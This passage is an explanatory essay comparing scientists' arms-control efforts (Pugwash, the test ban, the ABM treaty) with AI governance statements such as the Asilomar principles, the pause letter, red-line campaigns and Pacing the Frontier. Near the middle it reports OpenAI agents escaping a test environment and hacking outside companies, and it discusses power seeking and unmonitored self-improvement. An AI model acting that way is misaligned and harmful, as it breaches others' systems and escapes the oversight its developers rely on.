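But the black boxes did not end the argument over inspections. By March the Soviet Union was offering three a year and the United States wanted seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. That summer the two governments and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty therefore did not need or use the black boxes, though they are the clearest example of a Pugwash idea reaching negotiators.

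Better science did not settle the matter either. In July 1962 the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, suggested that new results from the government's seismic research might make control posts inside the Soviet Union unnecessary. His superiors told him the same day that they had not decided to give up the posts or reduce inspections, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

The governments had strong reasons of their own to sign a partial ban. Declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive point to public fear of fallout, the Soviet Union's split with China, and pressure in both countries to keep testing. A ban that still allowed underground tests suited all three. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had other private channels, including Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between them from October 1962.

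Some historians give Pugwash more credit. Kai-Henrik Barth, whom Kraft and Sachse cite, regards it as a source of ideas that shaped the 1963 treaty. The scientists may have helped keep the negotiations from collapsing, but the treaty's terms depended more on what the governments could accept.

### Missile defences and the 1972 treaty

The case against missile defences is less obvious than the case against nuclear tests. If one country can shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival will build more missiles to get through. A country with such defences may also be tempted to strike first, expecting to stop most of the missiles its rival has left. Limiting defences can therefore slow the race in offensive weapons and make an attack less attractive.

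The American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann put this argument to a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964. It did not persuade the Soviet leadership quickly, and Premier Alexei Kosygin still argued for missile defences at his 1967 summit with President Johnson. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such systems.

The political scientist Bernd Kubbig studied the part that Pugwash and a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of it played in this change. He called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers", which suggests that they made it possible to discuss the subject, a more modest claim than that they produced the treaty.

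The governments could also have reached the same conclusion on their own. Missile defences were expensive, and each country had reason to think the other could overwhelm them with extra missiles or decoys. The US plans faced strong opposition in the Senate.

Scientists still more likely influenced the ABM Treaty than the test ban. They presented a specific argument that Soviet officials at first resisted, and the treaty later followed its logic. But that sequence does not show who changed the leaders' minds. The argument also did not persuade everyone on the Soviet side. In the late 1960s, one Soviet institute proposed shooting down warheads with lasers or particle beams, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, Physics Today, 2026).

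### The 1980s: the same problem under a different leader

Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran were among the physicists who revived East-West work on arms control in the 1980s. After President Reagan proposed a space-based missile shield in 1983, Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues to ask whether they still opposed such defences. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty "strengthened rather than weakened". The exchange led to a series of visits.

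Their best-known project addressed the problem that negotiators had failed to solve in 1963. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests in August 1985, but Reagan did not join him. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, obtained government approval over a weekend and signed the agreement. By 9 July American seismologists were in Kazakhstan with their equipment.

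They used seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers usually recorded. A 1979 recording from Norway illustrates the advantage. It showed a distant earthquake at 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, while a nuclear test of only half a kiloton in Kazakhstan stood out at 3.2 to 5.2 hertz.

The stations had a visible political effect in the United States. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a halt to all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took another six years to agree. A full test ban treaty followed in 1996 but has not come into force because nine of the required states, including the United States, have not ratified it.

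This is the strongest case for scientists' influence, because a private agreement between them put working instruments on the ground. The account comes from three participants, who have reason to overstate their own role. But they give most of the credit to Gorbachev, and this fits the dates, since he had stopped testing nine months before the workshop. In 1963 the Soviet Union had offered black boxes but would not accept as many inspections as Washington wanted. In 1986 it let American scientists work near its main test site. Seismology had improved by then, but the Soviet Union also had a new leader who had decided that openness served his purposes.

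Some of the contact was less public. From 1981, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences met regularly with Soviet scientists and issued no joint statements. The committee kept American officials fully informed, according to Gottstein (2011) in *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future*.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard tried to restrain nuclear physics before the bomb existed. In 1939 he realised that nuclear fission might produce a chain reaction, and he asked other physicists not to publish results that could help Nazi Germany build a weapon. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which was working on the same question, published anyway. By 1940 American physicists had agreed to hold back sensitive papers, and the results they withheld included Szilard's own measurements on graphite.

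*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Grace, who also wrote the Asilomar case study, concluded that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success in this episode. His efforts probably helped prepare the way for wartime censorship. But voluntary silence failed as soon as one leading group refused to join, and it became more effective only as the war got governments involved.

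Szilard's aim also differed from a red line because he wanted to keep a weapon from one particular enemy, and in the same period he was urging the American government to take fission seriously. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, so the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that an AI developer could rely on secrecy to gain much time for safety work.

### Does the nuclear lesson carry over to AI?

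Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which policies are unlikely to work. Three of the differences affect whether scientists could repeat what Pugwash did.

Verification is the most technical of them. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks it may be manageable if inspectors focus on the specialised chips used to train advanced models. Other researchers point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Limits on chips would also do little to control models that have already been released.

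In 1963 governments banned only the nuclear tests they could monitor without inspectors. An AI treaty made in the same way might cover large training runs, which need a great many chips, but omit deception and power seeking, which nobody can measure from outside. Such a treaty could still be worth having, even without some of the limits that AI scientists most want.

The governments that signed nuclear treaties owned the weapons, so they could carry out their promises directly. An AI treaty would be harder to carry out, because governments would also have to regulate the companies that own the models. Nuclear power is a more encouraging comparison, because regulators already require private operators to show that their risks stay below a set limit. Several works in Hatz's review recommend something similar for AI.

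Political leaders also need to see the danger in roughly the same way. Experts still disagree about the risks of AI, whereas after Hiroshima no government could doubt what nuclear weapons did. Even that shared knowledge did not produce agreement at once. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China could view a limit on AI the same way if the limit froze an American advantage.

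Scientists today have mixed access to leaders. Some of the Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements help to lead their country's AI safety institute, a position a little like that of the Soviet Pugwash delegates. But von Hippel and his co-authors found that the current governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington "have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists". Scientific American's *We Need Scientific Brainstorming about Shared Global Dangers* reports that in-person seminars in Beijing between Chinese nuclear weapons physicists and Western colleagues, which began in 1988, have ended under Xi Jinping, although the talks continue online.

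Scientists' access to political leaders can change quickly, as it did when Gorbachev took power. Scientists who have already worked out a proposal can then use that access, but the history of Pugwash gives little reason to think that they can create it.

### Pugwash turns to AI

Pugwash has now taken up AI. In July 2026 it helped organise a Nobel laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war on the grounds of the papal villas at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. Pugwash's secretary general, Karen Hallberg, told the meeting that humanity stood at "another historic crossroads", according to the organisation's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. More than 200 people took part, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

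According to Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin's *AI for peace* (2026), the participants issued the Rome Declaration and over a dozen laureates signed it. Much of the full text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons. The signatories wanted a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, and wrote that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch.

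The Rome signatories also said that no organisation should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same, and no government should allow it, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". This is weaker than the Beijing red line, which requires human approval and help, because a company could leave the whole process to machines if it could monitor them and switch them off. The signatories did not specify who would judge whether a company had that ability.

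They asked governments and companies to set up shared arrangements for verification and evaluation, so that a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI would be possible. They ended with the Manifesto's best-known words, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest".

The declaration is also closer in form to the Manifesto than to the private conferences that followed the Manifesto. Its signatories appealed publicly to the world and left others to work out how to check compliance. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules.

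## What happened when AI researchers tried it: the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and later statements

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to the conference grounds where the biologists had met in 1975. The attendees agreed on 23 principles, including one against cutting corners on safety. Several people who signed them lead companies that have since raced each other to build more powerful systems.

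### How the institute arrived at 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute held an earlier conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. Afterwards it published open letters on beneficial AI and on autonomous weapons, according to its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of the views in them. They merged overlapping ideas into draft principles, asked the attendees for changes and additions, and revised the list heavily before the conference. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported, as the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains.

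The 90% threshold favoured wording that hardly anyone minded. In a group of 100, eleven people could block a principle.

Sources disagree on how many people attended the 2017 meeting. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study of the principles, gives a figure of over 1,000, but this is almost certainly a mistake. It also calls the event an invitation-only workshop, and the Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* puts attendance at just over 100. The larger figure is closer to the number of people who signed the principles afterwards. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose three co-founders took part in the meeting, reported in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) that more than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January. The total later reached 5,720, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers.

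### What the principles asked for

Most of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are a single sentence long. Four of them cover much the same ground as today's red lines:

- Race avoidance (principle 5): teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.
- AI arms race (18): countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
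- Recursive self-improvement (22): systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth must be under "strict safety and control measures".
- Common good (23): developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all of humanity "rather than one state or organization".

None of the 2017 Asilomar principles is a true red line. Principle 22 allows self-improving systems under "strict safety and control measures" but does not define "strict". The 2024 Beijing statement is tougher, ruling out self-improvement without explicit human approval and help. Principle 23 comes closest to a prohibition, since it says superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, but any developer can claim to be doing that.

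The signatories also interpreted the same principles differently. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but told the institute that it "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming soon. He was more worried about job losses. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported it because he thought researchers should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible.

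Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk all signed. So did Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI threatens human survival, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes. People with such different views and interests could sign because the principles committed them to nothing specific. Nobody was responsible for interpreting the principles or checking whether companies followed them. The institute could not cut off a developer's funding, as NIH could with biologists. Binding duties would probably not have reached 90% agreement.

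Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not on the list for Asilomar, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he argued that the public would have to "trust technology elites" to interpret the vague wording fairly. He wanted developers to disclose what every advanced system was for and how it worked. He also suggested that governments could find hidden AI projects by their heavy use of processors and electricity, an early version of the chip-based verification that researchers discuss today.

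### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter quoted principle 20, which calls for planning and managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said this was not happening. It collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Musk also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

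No major developer paused in response to the pause letter. Like the biologists' letter of 1974, it called for a temporary halt to a defined kind of work so that experts could write safety rules, but most of its signatories were not doing that work themselves.

That May, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, TIME reported. The statement contained no specific demands. Leaders of AI companies had also supported the 2017 principles, so their support seems to have depended more on whether a statement would slow them down than on how alarming it was.

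A security breach and a government restriction have since had more effect on developers than the scientists' letter did. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with US export controls.

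### Blue and Hogan's critique

Blue and Hogan argue that the institute copied the faults of the original Asilomar conference, which historians had already criticised for letting scientists define the problem. They accuse the institute of setting the agenda for its own ends, excluding the public and strengthening the industry's control over AI.

They see the principles as a vehicle for longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They think this draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and discrimination. The principles only partly support this criticism. Five of the 23 are about longer-term issues, while others deal with privacy, court decisions and sharing the wealth that AI creates. But the institute chose to quote a longer-term principle in the pause letter.

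Blue and Hogan also contrast the laboratory hazards that biologists understood in 1975 with the AI conference's "doomsday speculations". That contrast is much less convincing now, because two years after they published it, OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies without being told to. Present harms may still have received too little attention, but loss of control is no longer a problem only for the distant future.

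Blue and Hogan's argument about the public is better supported. The Future of Life Institute itself describes its conferences as "invite-only", and Blue and Hogan point out that leading critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. Hibbard's case suggests that even a sympathetic researcher could not get his objection heard.

The institute has since looked for support well beyond AI research. Its October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. More than 106,000 people have now signed.

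In March 2026 the institute joined the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and several parents' groups in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The coalition rejects industry self-regulation, which Blue and Hogan consider the main fault of the Asilomar model. But a wider list of supporters is not enough for them, because they want the public to help decide what AI is for, and signing a statement gives people little say in that.

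Blue and Hogan quote Paul Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for scientists to regulate it themselves. This is a strong objection to the 2017 principles, which let company leaders endorse safety without giving anything up, but it applies much less to the institute's later work. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign the pause letter, and in February 2026 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write red lines into law.

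### A second set of Asilomar principles

In April 2026 more than 100 people met at Asilomar to discuss how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reports that the participants included staff from frontier developers, US national laboratories and several foreign ministries. A private donor, George C. Lee II, paid for the event.

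The conference secretariat published seven principles in June. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) include a red line in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*: AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons". The Rome Declaration contains a similar limit. Berke, Herzog and colleagues also want developers to assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, and to have legal and financial obligations that reflect the risk of extinction.

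The secretariat adopted the text itself, "on the basis of deliberations" among the participants. It therefore didn't need wording that 90% of them would accept, which may be one reason the principles are more specific than those of 2017. But outsiders can't tell how many of the participants, including those from AI companies and foreign ministries, agree with the principles.

These principles are not binding either, but the organisers at least plan to continue. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that companies are often the first to notice new dangers but have often not restricted models that make them money. They propose a standing forum where developers and weapons experts would jointly decide which capabilities need limits.

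### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call, launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, asked governments rather than developers to agree on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), over 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed. The signatories included IDAIS co-founders Bengio and Andrew Yao, and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

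The organisers cited international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. Governments set the limits in both cases, so these precedents fit the campaign's demand better than the biologists' voluntary pause does.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a background article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes bans on certain uses of AI from bans on certain behaviours by AI systems. The European Union's AI Act already bans some uses, such as public social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their conduct. Bans on behaviour are harder to write. The article recommends starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using further examples to narrow the grey area between them.

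This should work fairly well for self-replication, because copying is an identifiable act. For power seeking, the article suggests banning any action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That is more precise than the Beijing wording, but it could also stop a system from renting extra computing power for a harmless task.

Developers would then have to prove that their systems comply. The article concedes that for many current language models, "probably they cannot", because nobody understands well enough how the models work and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. It recommends setting the requirement anyway, as regulators do for nuclear power, and making developers redesign their systems if necessary. A strict agreement could keep many of today's most profitable models off the market, which is partly why governments might hesitate.

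As of 5 December 2026, they have not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted by the end of the month.

### *Pacing the Frontier* and the moratorium of 1974

Unlike most earlier signatories, the employees who published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026 worked on the systems in question. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option.

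| | Biologists' letter, 1974 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Eleven scientists, some of whom did such experiments | 1,386 employees of competing companies |
| Whom they asked | Scientists throughout the world, including themselves | The US government |
| What they asked for | A halt to two types of experiment | Tools for slowing AI research later |
| Time limit | An international meeting early the next year | None |
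| Cost to the signers | Delay to their own research | No work given up |

Signing may still have felt risky, since 267 of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which employed most of the signers, both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. By one estimate, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the first day.

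Berg's committee had responded to the same competitive pressure by asking everyone to stop together. Most AI employees cannot stop their companies' work, but some of the signatories can, including Amodei, who runs Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

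Nate Soares of MIRI thought the petition was "softpedaling" the danger, since phrases like "emerging risks" could mean anything from software security to human extinction. The blogger thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and allowed more people to sign. That is probably true, and the institute made the same trade-off in 2017 with its 90% threshold. Unlike the 2017 principles, though, the petition contains a specific request, so people can tell whether the government has granted it.

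In September, five state lawmakers called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with independent verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The five had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. They appealed to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a substitute for legislation.

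This is closer to the 1974 moratorium, because the developers themselves would have to agree to hold back. But an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, a problem one of the OpenAI signatories raised in July. The companies would also have to decide what to slow, whereas the biologists could name the experiments they wanted to stop. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) wrote on 18 November that the trouble with pacing is that "no one knows what that means".

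### How governments have responded

*Pacing the Frontier* won some support in Congress. A week after the petition appeared, the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer issued a statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), calling for mandatory rules on AI.

President Trump opposes international control of AI. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. He thereby came close to refusing the petition's request that his government support an international effort to make a slowdown possible.

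Much of the American debate is about China, as US companies and officials fear that slowing down would let Chinese developers catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. He acknowledges the argument could weaken if export controls on chips failed or China pooled its computing power. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss the idea at their AI talks in September.

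Other governments have been more receptive. In early September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). On the day of Trump's speech, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Mandatory testing would go further than the voluntary accord that six American companies signed with the White House, but the leaders' call does not oblige any developer to submit to testing.

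Autonomous weapons, the subject of principle 18, have come closest to formal negotiations. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for talks on a binding treaty to begin in November. The institute sponsored the forum with six governments and several other organisations. Governments agreed on 21 November to start drafting international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They gave experts two years to write the text and left open whether it would be legally binding.

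Two days later, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also asked them to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres's deadline falls almost eleven months after the one set by the Global Call.
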